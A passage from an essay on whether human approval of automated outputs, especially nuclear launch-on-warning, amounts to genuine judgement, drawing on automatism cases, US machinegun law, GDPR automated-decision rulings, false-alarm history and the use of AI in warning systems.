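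Organisations can improve their routines. If the shopkeeper runs out of soup every December, he will eventually start ordering earlier. In the later preface, Steinbruner called this kind of logic "adaptive" and compared it to natural selection, which has produced very successful behaviour that nobody designed. But an organisation can adapt only to mistakes it survives, and it might not survive a launch on a false alarm.

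When a war comes about like this, the tracing principle leads back to the people who designed the routines, even though it is hard to see whom to blame in a sequence that could be described entirely as signals and responses. A famous example of Anscombe's helps to show how the designers differ from the people who carry the routines out. A man is pumping drinking water into a house where the leaders of a murderous state live with their families. Someone else has poisoned the water at its source and has told him so. Because he knows, we can ask him why he is poisoning the household. If nobody had told him, he would still have been pumping intentionally, but not poisoning anyone intentionally.

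Most people in a military routine are closer to a man at the pump who has heard nothing about any poison. A technician who reports a signal and an officer who confirms a warning know what they are doing only under those descriptions. The people who designed the routine know, or ought to know, more about how the parts fit together. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, says that responsibility depends partly on what people should have known about their actions.

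### Skill without conscious thought

A sceptic may object that an officer who acts automatically is no cause for concern, since everybody acts that way most of the time. In *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being*, Bargh and Chartrand reviewed evidence that people have quite a limited capacity for conscious, intentional control, and concluded that most moment-to-moment mental life must happen without it. A pianist does not choose each finger movement separately, yet nobody says she has lost control of her playing. If fast, unreflective action is acceptable in pianists and surgeons, the sceptic may argue, it seems unfair to criticise a well-drilled officer for it.

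But the pianist's playing still depends on what is happening around her. If the singer she is accompanying slows down, she slows down too, perhaps before she has noticed. Ryle's careful driver would brake for the donkey without first considering a proposition about donkeys. People like this act automatically in that they give little conscious thought to each movement, but we say they are in control because they would have acted differently if the facts had been different. The worry about launch on warning is that the officer would have acted the same way even if the facts had been different.

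So the officer may act quickly and without reflection, provided he has the right skill. Running through a checklist smoothly is also a skill, and to an observer it might look the same. But an officer who has only that skill will approve a false alarm that passes the three checks as smoothly as he would a real attack.

This answer to the sceptic has a drawback, because it makes the officer's control depend on what he would have done in circumstances that never arose. Ryle held that what we say about people's minds in general consists largely of testable claims about what they could and would do. We can easily test the marksman by moving the target and asking him to fire again. To test the officer, we would have to show him false alarms mixed with convincing attacks, without telling him which were which, and count how many of each he got right.

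## How courts and statutes define an automatic act or decision

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a person acted automatically. They judge a single event from the evidence each side brings and the wording of a statute or an earlier judgment, and can't test the person on a mixture of real and false cases and count the mistakes. They also have to settle a practical question, such as whether to punish a driver or whether a company owes a worker an explanation. Judges have therefore given "automatic" several meanings. An officer who approves a missile warning after four minutes with a checklist would be acting automatically under some of these meanings but not others.

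### Acts without control by the mind

In criminal law, a person is not guilty of something his body did without his control. This defence is called *automatism*, and a much-cited definition comes from the House of Lords' *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961). George Bratty had strangled an 18-year-old family friend during a drive in December 1960. He told the police that he had felt "a sort of a blackness", and his lawyers suggested that he had had an epileptic attack. The jury rejected a plea of insanity, and the judge refused to let them consider automatism separately.

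The House of Lords agreed with the judge. The only cause anyone had suggested was a disease of the mind, and the jury had already rejected that. Lord Denning defined an involuntary act as one "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm or a reflex, or one done by a person who is not conscious of what he is doing, such as a sleepwalker.

Law students usually learn what an automatic act is from the example of a driver attacked by a swarm of bees, which they associate with the 1958 English case *Hill v Baxter*. The driver in that case said that an unidentified illness had made him unconscious before he hit another car, but he lost because he had too little evidence of it. According to tutor2u's study guide *Hill v Baxter (1958)*, a driver who crashes because bees attack him or because he has a stroke is not guilty. The driver attacked by bees still has his hands on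 the wheel, but the stings cause them to move.

Lord Denning defined involuntary acts narrowly. He told the House of Lords that an act is not involuntary merely because the person has forgotten it, did not foresee its consequences or could not control the impulse. An officer who approved a false alarm in terror therefore could not plead automatism by saying that fear overcame him, because he read the screen, knew that he was confirming an attack and moved his own finger.

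Australian judges have considered whether an act done in haste is voluntary. In *Ryan v The Queen* (1967), a robber was pointing a cocked rifle at a service station attendant with one hand and trying to tie him up with the other. The attendant moved suddenly and the robber's finger pressed the trigger, unintentionally by his account. Chief Justice Barwick said the robber might have fired to harm the attendant, only to frighten him, or in panic with no specific intention, or his finger might have moved in a convulsive reflex. Barwick considered all of these voluntary except the reflex. Justice Gaudron later discussed the case in the High Court of Australia's *Murray v The Queen* (2002), which concerned a shotgun that went off during a quarrel.

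Another judge in the 1967 case, Justice Windeyer, accepted that the robber might not have fired if he had had time to think, but doubted that the shot was involuntary "merely because the mind worked quickly and impulsively". This only weakly supports the view that a quick decision is still a decision, because the judges had to find only that the robber acted, not that he had weighed anything. A man who shoots in panic, with no purpose, acts voluntarily but without fresh judgement.

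The defence comes closest to the officer's situation in *Automatism*, the Judicial Commission of New South Wales's guidance for trial judges. Besides sleepwalking and head injuries, it lists temporary dissociation after a severe emotional shock, if an ordinary person's mind would probably not have withstood the shock either. News of a nuclear attack could well be such a shock. But the officer would have to be unable to control his acts, and it is hard to imagine him completing a checklist in that state.

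Two of the judges in the robber's case, Justices Taylor and Owen, gave less weight to the trigger. They said that pulling it could not be isolated from what the robber had done before, which included loading and cocking the rifle, leaving the safety catch off and pointing it at a man who might resist. People who trace a launch back to those who wrote the procedure reason in a similar way. But as Gaudron explained in the High Court of Australia, murder in New South Wales then included killing someone through recklessness or an obviously dangerous act. Under Queensland's code, which applied to the shotgun case, presenting a loaded gun might make the killing manslaughter but not murder. How far back a judge can look depends on how the legislature has defined the offence, so these cases give the third view no general support.

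Courts also presume that an act was voluntary until the defence produces some evidence that it was not. Lord Denning thought that a man's own word would rarely be enough, and he quoted a judge who called a blackout "one of the first refuges of a guilty conscience". The suspicion is reasonable, since a defendant has a lot to gain if the court accepts that he acted automatically. A government that has to defend its weapons launch procedure has the opposite incentive, because it wants people to believe that a person made the decision.

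Even the boundary of the automatism defence depends on what the court intends to do with the defendant. Lord Denning compared two men who had each hit a relative with a hammer, apparently without knowing what they were doing. Stanley Charlson, who may have had a brain tumour, was acquitted. Kemp, who had hardened arteries, was found "guilty but insane". Denning thought the tumour should also have counted as a disease of the mind, because someone whose disorder has led to violence and may do so again belongs in hospital. This is a sensible test for defendants, but it is not suitable for classifying launch procedures.

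### How much the shooter has to do

In the English example, the bees took away the driver's control of his own limbs. In American firearms law, the dispute has been over how much of the shooter's work a mechanism can do before the weapon counts as automatic. The National Firearms Act of 1934 restricts machineguns, which it defines as weapons that "automatically" fire more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the US Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether this definition covers a semi-automatic rifle with a bump stock.

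An ordinary semi-automatic rifle fires once each time the shooter pulls the trigger. A bump stock lets the rifle slide back and forth while he keeps his trigger finger still on a ledge. When the rifle fires, the recoil drives it backwards, away from his finger, and the trigger resets. His other hand keeps pushing the front of the rifle forward, so the trigger bumps into his finger and the rifle fires again. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 shots a minute, compared with about 60 for a regular person pulling the trigger each time and 700 to 950 for a military M16 in automatic mode.

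In October 2017 a gunman using rifles fitted with bump stocks killed 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas and wounded more than 500. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had concluded on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machineguns, but in 2018 it issued a rule classifying them as machineguns. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued, and he won by six votes to three.

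Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the trigger functions once per shot, because it has to reset before the next one. A bump stock only shortens the time between these functions, as a shooter with a "lightning-fast trigger finger" would. Thomas added that the rifle would not be firing automatically even if the whole burst counted as a single function, because the shooter also has to keep the right pressure on the front grip. If he pushes too hard, the trigger won't reset, and if he pushes too gently, it won't hit his finger with enough force. Continuous fire therefore takes one function of the trigger "and then some". ATF itself accepted this reasoning for the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that fires repeatedly if the user holds the trigger down and works the pump with his other hand.

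Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that a weapon can fire automatically and still need human input. A soldier has to keep pressing the trigger of an M16 to keep it firing. She saw no real difference between pressing back on a trigger and pressing forward on a grip. Thomas answered that holding the trigger down is what makes the trigger function, not something the shooter does in addition.

Sotomayor looked instead at the work the device took over from the shooter. A shooter can bump-fire an ordinary rifle by hooking his finger through a belt loop, but he then has to control the recoil, keep the finger in place and bring the rifle forward by his own strength and skill. With a bump stock, he only rests his finger and pushes. She also cited an owner who had put a motor-driven fishing reel inside his rifle's trigger guard. When he pulled a switch, the reel worked the trigger repeatedly. An appeals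 court had held that the modified rifle was a machinegun, although the trigger moved for every shot.

At 800 shots a minute, a rifle fires more than 13 times a second, too fast for the shooter to weigh each shot. Neither side of the court thought this mattered. The justices disagreed about whether the fire was mechanised, which they assessed by dividing the work between the shooter's arms and a mechanism. The shooter made any judgement about his target before the first shot, though he could stop firing at any moment by relaxing his arm.

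The majority's reasoning supports the view that a required human act is enough for human control. If the shooter must perform one further act, however little thought it takes, the rifle falls outside the definition, no matter how fast it fires. Thomas observed that Congress could have linked the definition to a weapon's rate of fire but did not.

Sotomayor's approach is more useful to someone who doubts that an approval adds anything. They could list what an officer used to do and see how much of it the computer and the checklist now do. When the REACT upgrade handed the checking of launch orders to a computer, for instance, the Minuteman crews kept their keys but no longer did most of the checks. But counting tasks can also mislead, because a machine that takes over all the routine work might leave an officer freer to ask whether the attack is real.

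Justice Samuel Alito had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he joined the majority because he thought the text left him no choice. Sotomayor quoted a seller who advertised bump stocks as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". If a rule says that a person must perform some act before a weapon fires, manufacturers will probably read it just as literally and build weapons that require someone only to hold down a button.

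### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. This can apply to decisions about loans and jobs, and the preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

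If "solely" were read literally, a company could avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm". European judges made this harder in 2023.

*OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether a person will repay. It told OQ her score and outlined the method, but kept the weighting secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

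The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that the judges read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that they relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave when a score is too low. According to the National Law Review, it is enough that the score in fact rules the person out, even if a lender formally decides afterwards.

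So the judges placed the decision at an earlier stage without having to find out what any loan officer was thinking. Clifford Johnson could have argued similarly in 1984 that, if presidents always followed the warning staff's advice, the staff made the decision when they confirmed the attack, regardless of any later approvals.

How often a person follows a machine is weak evidence of whether he exercises any judgment. A careful lender might examine every score the machine gives, find nearly all of them sound, and follow those, while a careless one might follow all of them without looking. Their records would differ only on the few bad scores.

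The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human step in automated decisions in April 2023, in three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. According to the barrister Turner (2023), the drivers were challenging opaque algorithms that managed, fined and sacked them. Uber had closed some of their accounts for suspected fraud. It claimed that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a risk team in Cracow then investigated each case by hand. The court of first instance accepted this argument, but the appeal judges rejected it.

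According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023), the appeal judges found that Uber had not shown the investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber could not give examples or numbers of cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block before deciding whether to close his account. The judges therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind them. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), notes that the drivers of both companies won most of the information they had asked for. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber lost a further ruling that October for failing to comply.

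The missing conversations mattered because a driver might have given the team information that the software lacked. This comes close to the idea of fresh judgement, since the judges wanted evidence that the review could have ended differently if the facts had required it. They also expected Uber to provide that evidence, whereas a criminal court presumes that a person was in control. In this case, the company stood to gain if a human had decided. The ruling shows only that Uber could not prove that the people in Cracow had thought about the cases, not that they never did.

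A person who suspects that nobody looked at his case often has no way to find out. The EU's top court helped with this in a February 2025 ruling about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula was not enough. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, from a 2026 Dutch class action, concerns decisions that the claimants say involve no human at all. They say that Uber's software sets the pay for each ride and chooses the driver. If they are right, these decisions have no human reviewers, like the Cracow team, whose role could be disputed.

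Britain has since added an explicit test to its own version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may make regulations declaring that a certain kind of involvement does or does not count. They could therefore decide this question in advance for a whole class of cases, whereas the Amsterdam judges decided it from the evidence before them.

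European data protection authorities had made this idea more specific in their 2018 guidelines, which say that a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The officer at the warning centre has the authority to reject a warning and may well have the competence. Considering all the relevant data is harder, because in four minutes he may see only what the system shows him. Under these guidelines, a lack of time would matter because it keeps relevant information from him, which is also the best version of Johnson's argument.

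### A letter that nobody decided to write

Data protection law treats a machine's output as a decision that somebody can contest, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an administrative law case, Australian judges refused to treat a computer-generated letter as a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a letter saying that he could pay a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. He paid on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest, because nobody had ever decided to waive it. An officer had entered information into a template, and a computer had produced the letter.

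Two of the three judges in the Full Court of the Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had considered whether to cancel the interest. In Elizabeth Anscombe's terms, the officer intentionally sent a letter without intentionally cancelling a debt.

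Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal concept of a decision has to adapt to technology, because machines now do part or all of the deciding. He also worried about people who arrange their affairs around an official letter and then learn that it had no legal effect. He seems right, at least about the effect on the taxpayer, since the majority's focus on the human mind meant that the government did not have to honour its letter.

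The same could happen with a weapon. If a government accepted that a launch had followed its trigger without anyone weighing the case, it could say, on the majority's reasoning, that there had been no decision for anyone to answer for. Some Australian statutes prevent this in ordinary administration. The Migration Act, for example, treats a decision by an approved computer program as the minister's own. This makes the minister answerable for the decision, but it does not mean the minister considered the case.

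The mental process required by *Pintarich* is also easy to satisfy, because even a hurried conclusion counts. An officer who ticks three boxes and tells himself that the attack is real has reached a conclusion, even if he would have reached it whatever the screen showed.

### Comparing the tests

The table shows how each test would apply to that officer, who knows what he is doing but would have approved any warning. None of the bodies of law behind these tests covers his case.

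| Test | What a court has to find out | Concerned with | Result for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatism, House of Lords | Whether his mind controlled his body | Whether a person acted | Not automatic |
| Machinegun definition, US Supreme Court majority | Whether firing takes anything beyond one function of the trigger | Whether a person acted | Not automatic |
| Machinegun definition, US Supreme Court dissent | How much of the shooter's work the device has taken over | What the person contributed, physically | Unclear |
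| "Decision", *Pintarich* majority | Whether an official reached a conclusion | Whether a person thought, but not how well | A decision |
| GDPR Article 22, Court of Justice of the European Union | Whether the outcome depends strongly on the machine's output | What the person contributed | Automated |
| GDPR Article 22, Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Whether the review was more than symbolic | What the person contributed | Automated, unless his side can show otherwise |
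| UK Act of 2025 | Whether human involvement was meaningful | What the person contributed | Probably automated |

The tests under which the officer's response counts as automated come from data protection law and don't apply to weapons as they stand. The GDPR does not cover national security, and a state could bring a launch procedure under one of its exceptions by passing a law to authorise it. More importantly, the tests depend on conditions that launch on warning lacks.

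One difference is the number of cases. Lenders use SCHUFA's scores often enough for a court to see what usually follows a bad one. No country has launched nuclear missiles on a warning, so nobody can say how strongly a president would draw on sensor data. Conventional weapons produce more cases, but the records are usually secret. The drivers could go to court to demand their data, whereas people who are attacked are rarely in a position to ask who reviewed the attack.

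Another is the chance to correct mistakes. Data protection law can let a machine decide first because a person can review the decision later. Uber can reopen an account, and a lender can reconsider a loan. Article 22 makes later human intervention one of the safeguards for the automated decisions it permits. For a missile in flight, human review is useful only if it comes before the decision.

Uber could also have satisfied the Amsterdam judges by hiring more people in Cracow, having them telephone each driver, and keeping the account blocked for another day while they did so. Under launch on warning, officers must decide before the incoming missiles land. A government can give them better information in the first few minutes, but it cannot give them another day. If there is too little time for a meaningful review, the government can pass the test only by waiting for the attack to land.

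## Whether a warning of missile attack can be judged in minutes

Anyone who reviews a missile warning has to finish before the missiles land, and has only the time not used by the sensors, the staff and the launch crews to judge it.

### The minutes available

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In *Loose cannons*, the former launch officer Blair (2020) set out what Americans would have to do in that time to launch on warning. He expected the first warheads to land after 27 to 30 minutes. The table uses 27 minutes and rounds his timings to whole minutes.

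| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust | 1 |
| Warning staff report how confident they are | 3 |
| Officers reach the president and his advisers | 5 |
| An officer briefs the president on the threat and his options | 1 |
| The president deliberates | 7 |
| Pentagon staff check his identity and send the order | 3 |
| Crews check the order and send the launch signal | 2 |
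| The missiles leave their silos in turn | 5 |

The steps before the president's decision take ten minutes and those after it take another ten, which leaves him seven. Blair himself wrote "roughly six", and Ronald Reagan also said six. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, which argues against fast launches, puts his time at 12 minutes at most and probably much less.

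Estimates of the later steps vary too. A 1975 study by RAND, a research institute, allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles were high in the air. The defence contractor McDonnell Douglas had allowed 15 minutes just for sending the order and the crews' work. Blair, who had served on a crew, told the National Security Archive that the contractor was wrong and that crews needed three minutes at most.

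A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in only 10 to 15 minutes. The other steps in the table take 20 minutes, so the president would have no time to decide unless officers reached him at once and the missiles all left together. Even then he would have at most five minutes. William Odom, a White House aide, once took an early-morning call about a submarine missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

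In 1981, Pentagon analysts considered a worse case, in which the first strikes hit the American command system only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile left the water. They found that no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have strong reason to use its submarines first, so the president would have seven minutes only in a more favourable case.

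If the missiles were launched from land, though, the president could learn something useful before he had to decide. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while ground radars track the missile itself, so a fault that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. On Blair's timeline, the radars pick up the missiles between the 10th and 15th minute, and the president has until the 17th. Clifford Johnson's argument, at its strongest, was that no information that distinguishes an attack from a false alarm can reach the president in time. This seems to be wrong for a land-based attack, but the radar data would arrive only a few minutes before the deadline, and it would help only if he waited for it.

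### A test with two numbers

In the time available, the person deciding has some chance *h* of authorising a launch if the attack is real, and some chance *f* of authorising one if the warning is a false alarm. His approval reflects judgement of the particular warning only to the extent that *h* exceeds *f*.

If *f* and *h* are both 1, he approves every launch, and the result is the same as if the sensors were wired directly to the silos. If both are 0.5, he stops half of the mistaken launches, but so would tossing a coin. If both are 0, he is the president who has resolved never to launch on a warning. He won't start a war by mistake, but he isn't distinguishing between warnings either. A low *f* therefore prevents mistaken launches, but he is exercising judgement only if *f* and *h* differ.

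The expected number of mistaken launches is *f* times the number of false alarms that reach the person. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten convincing false alarms reach American presidents over a century. If *f* is 1, the first one starts a war. The chance that at least one of the ten starts a war is about 65 per cent if *f* is 0.1, and about 10 per cent if *f* is 0.01.

Real attacks are also much rarer than false alarms. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a convincing false alarm comes once in ten years and a real attack once in a thousand, so that there are a hundred false alarms for every attack. Even a president with an *h* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.1 would approve ten of the hundred false alarms, and about eleven in twelve of his launches would be mistakes. For a launch to be more likely right than wrong, he would have to approve fewer than one in a hundred false alarms.

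This problem remains even when the warning system reports high confidence. On 5 October 1960 the American system indicated a massive missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) explains that a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had thought about when specifying how the system should behave.

In a crisis, a sensible president will be more willing to believe a warning. Unless he also gets better evidence, he will be more likely to believe false warnings as well as true ones, so his *f* will rise along with his *h*.

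### The false alarms

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine American warning conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. Some dealt with harmless sources of heat, and staff held others because technicians had moved or reconfigured a sensor, so these conferences should not be read as 3,703 occasions on which somebody prevented a war. Staff held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America.

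Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One came from a rocket body falling out of orbit. Another, in March 1980, came from Soviet missiles launched in a training exercise. The area one of them might have hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, once the staff worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

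The table lists the other two alongside the best-known Soviet and Russian cases. Its sources are Hart and Goldwater, Borning, and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

| Alarm | Who judged it | Evidence against an attack | Time taken | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979: a training tape | Officers in conference | Radars saw nothing | 6 minutes | Low |
| United States, 3 June 1980: a failed chip | Duty officers at the command posts | Sensors saw nothing, and the displays made no sense | About 3 minutes | Raised after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
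| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983: sunlight on clouds | Stanislav Petrov | Only five missiles, and his instinct | Minutes | High |
| Russia, 25 January 1995: a Norwegian research rocket | National leaders | Satellites saw no further launches | Unclear | Low |

In 1979 the officers saw no reason for doubt on their screens, because the tape simulated all the signs of a large attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The officers learned that the warning was false by asking the radar sites, which the tape had not affected.

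The 1980 alarm was easier to reject because the officers could see that something was wrong by comparing screens. The screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, then more of them 18 seconds later, then none, then land-based missiles. A failed chip was inserting twos instead of zeros, and doing so differently for each command post. When it failed again three days later, one post's display showed 6 missiles and another's showed 2020, according to a declassified summary from the National Security Archive.

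But one American response to these alarms was automatic. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of a missile attack. People carried out this response, but their *f* was 1 by design. In a memorandum to President Carter, published by the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended the practice, arguing that bombers caught on the ground would be lost. It was a reasonable precaution, since crews who had started their engines could switch them off again. The Air Force later changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the officer had to compare data directly from the sensors with data from NORAD before acting.

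Petrov had less to compare the warning with. His satellite appeared to be working properly, and he told his commanders that the alarm was false before he knew this. He reasoned partly that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. This was a good judgement about the case, but it would not have helped him with the American training tape, which simulated a large attack. We don't know what he would have done if his screen had shown five hundred missiles.

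In 1995 Russian radar detected a real rocket, launched from Norway. Its upper stages flew at speeds and heights like those of an American submarine-launched missile, and its path would have suited an attempt to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Russia still put its nuclear forces on full alert. Russia's leaders concluded that the alarm was false when no further missiles followed.

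Accounts of how quickly people judged these alarms don't quite agree. Blair wrote that in the two scariest American episodes, which he did not name, the warning crews took eight minutes instead of the required three, and their superiors fired them immediately. Borning gives six minutes for the 1979 alarm and 3 minutes 12 seconds for the one in June 1980. If Blair is right about the firings, they are more worrying than the delay, because the crews lost their jobs for taking too long to reach the correct answer.

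### What the record proves

Optimists argue that people stopped every known false alarm, usually within the time that a launch on warning would have allowed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the machines had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated" what they produced. Brown assured Carter, in a memorandum quoted by Time, that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. Borning, who worried a great deal about computers, agreed that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles.

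This is good evidence that trained staff can tell some false alarms from attacks in a few minutes, but weaker evidence of how reliably they do it. Someone who approved half of all false alarms would still have a one in 16 chance of rejecting four in a row. The record also provides no evidence about *h*, because nobody has had to recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

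There is even less evidence about presidents. None of the false alarms in the Senate report led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. Blair says that George W. Bush and Barack Obama learned of ambiguous threats as they happened, when missiles flew on confusing paths, but he doesn't describe either of them coming close to a decision to launch.

Critics add that none of these false alarms came during a real crisis. That is true of the four in the table, though 1983 was close. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and a presidential advisory board later concluded that the United States may have put relations on "a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Petrov's success is therefore the best evidence that a person can reject a warning when he has some reason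 to expect an attack, but it is only one case.

In November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received four reports in one night: unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet on the move. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together they might trigger NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on exercise. No launch followed, but each report had made the others more believable, and the report of jets might not have worried anyone on a quiet night.

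Borning expected a country with a launch-on-warning strategy to activate it only in a crisis. People would then be making irrevocable decisions when they were slowest to dismiss a warning. As far as the public knew when he wrote, nobody had tested the American and Soviet warning systems with both sides on high alert.

Presidents might also be under pressure to approve. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that planners had built a system to drive the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair wrote that launch on warning turns people into "virtual automatons". If that were literally true, both *h* and *f* would be close to 1 at every stage. But Butler was describing the planners' design, and Blair's experience was in a launch centre, where the crew's job was to execute orders. James Winnefeld, an admiral who commanded NORAD, watched many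 exercises and expected presidents to be uncertain. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), he worried that an uncertain president might launch on a false alarm (a high *f*) or fail to respond to an attack (a low *h*).

### From doubt to a standing option

American officials saw the danger of launching on warning before they had the means to do it. In 1960 National Security Council planners doubted that doctrine would permit anyone to fire missiles, which could not be recalled, on a warning alone. A witness told a historian that Robert McNamara was "furious" when a general justified new warning satellites as a way to make launch on warning possible, and that McNamara vowed the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office. In 1968 Strategic Air Command's planners wrote that launching on warning was the best military answer to one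 kind of submarine attack but "politically unacceptable".

The satellites came into service in the early 1970s, and launch crews began practising. Blair says he practised about a hundred times. The National Security Archive's documents show that officials increasingly valued the option because it worried the Soviet Union. An enemy who thought the American missiles might be launched before his own arrived would have less reason to attack them. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said in 1975 that it was no disadvantage to "appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard".

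In 1978 Pentagon analysts reported that a credible option might strengthen deterrence, but that the president shouldn't have to decide in a few minutes, even if he could. The option entered the nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979.

That autumn Odom tried to have it removed. He argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. He also thought the planners had chosen the targets badly, because many were silos that would be empty by then, and striking them could provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first one might destroy the warheads of the second. Odom's memorandum probably went no further than his superior. A few weeks later the training tape set off its false alarm, but the officers recognised that it was false, which suggests that the warning system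 was better than Odom thought.

Under Reagan's directive NSDD-13, American policy was not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". But the directive was also meant to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do, and it did not remove the option from the war plan. So when the Ninth Circuit looked for a launch-on-warning policy in Johnson's case, the president could still choose to launch on warning.

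Later presidents kept this arrangement. As a candidate in 2000, Bush called the quick-launch capability an unnecessary vestige of the Cold War, but he didn't end it as president. Obama's 2013 guidance told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning while keeping it available, and in January 2020 Blair described that guidance as still in force. The option survived into Joe Biden's presidency, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023).

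### Artificial intelligence in the warning system

If the problem is too little time, faster analysis of sensor data seems an obvious remedy. Software that recognised a launch sooner could give the president some of the time that staff now use. Nuclear powers have broadly said that people will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and this use of artificial intelligence would still leave that decision to them.

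Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that using AI to assess a warning would save time. A test may show that a system is highly accurate on average, but staff need to know whether it is right about the current warning. Systems that learn from data also make mistakes that a human observer would not, and their reasoning is often hard to inspect. Since a single error could lead to nuclear war, someone has to check the output, which may take at least as long as the software saved.

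Their argument rests on general weaknesses of machine learning, not on trials of a warning system, so it doesn't show how long the checking would take. A system that displayed its evidence clearly might be quick to check. It might also reject some false alarms that now reach people, so there would be fewer mistaken launches even if *f* stayed the same.

Falcone and colleagues give a reason to think *f* would change. Missile attacks are so rare that engineers would have to train the software largely on simulations, which depend on intelligence about other countries' weapons. A system trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Meanwhile, the staff would come to trust the system because it correctly reported "no attack" day after day, although a broken machine that could report nothing else would have the same record. If the software halved the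 number of false alarms but this trust doubled the chance that someone would approve one, the number of mistaken launches would not change.

The article opens with a fictional sergeant who used to check each alarm against the raw data. Since an upgrade, he can no longer see that data, and he has less than two minutes to report. A badly designed system could remove the same check in real life. In June 1980 the officers rejected the alarm because the sensors' own data contradicted the processed data. If software had already merged the two into a single high-confidence assessment, the officers would have had nothing to compare it with.

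### Ending the option or delaying the decision

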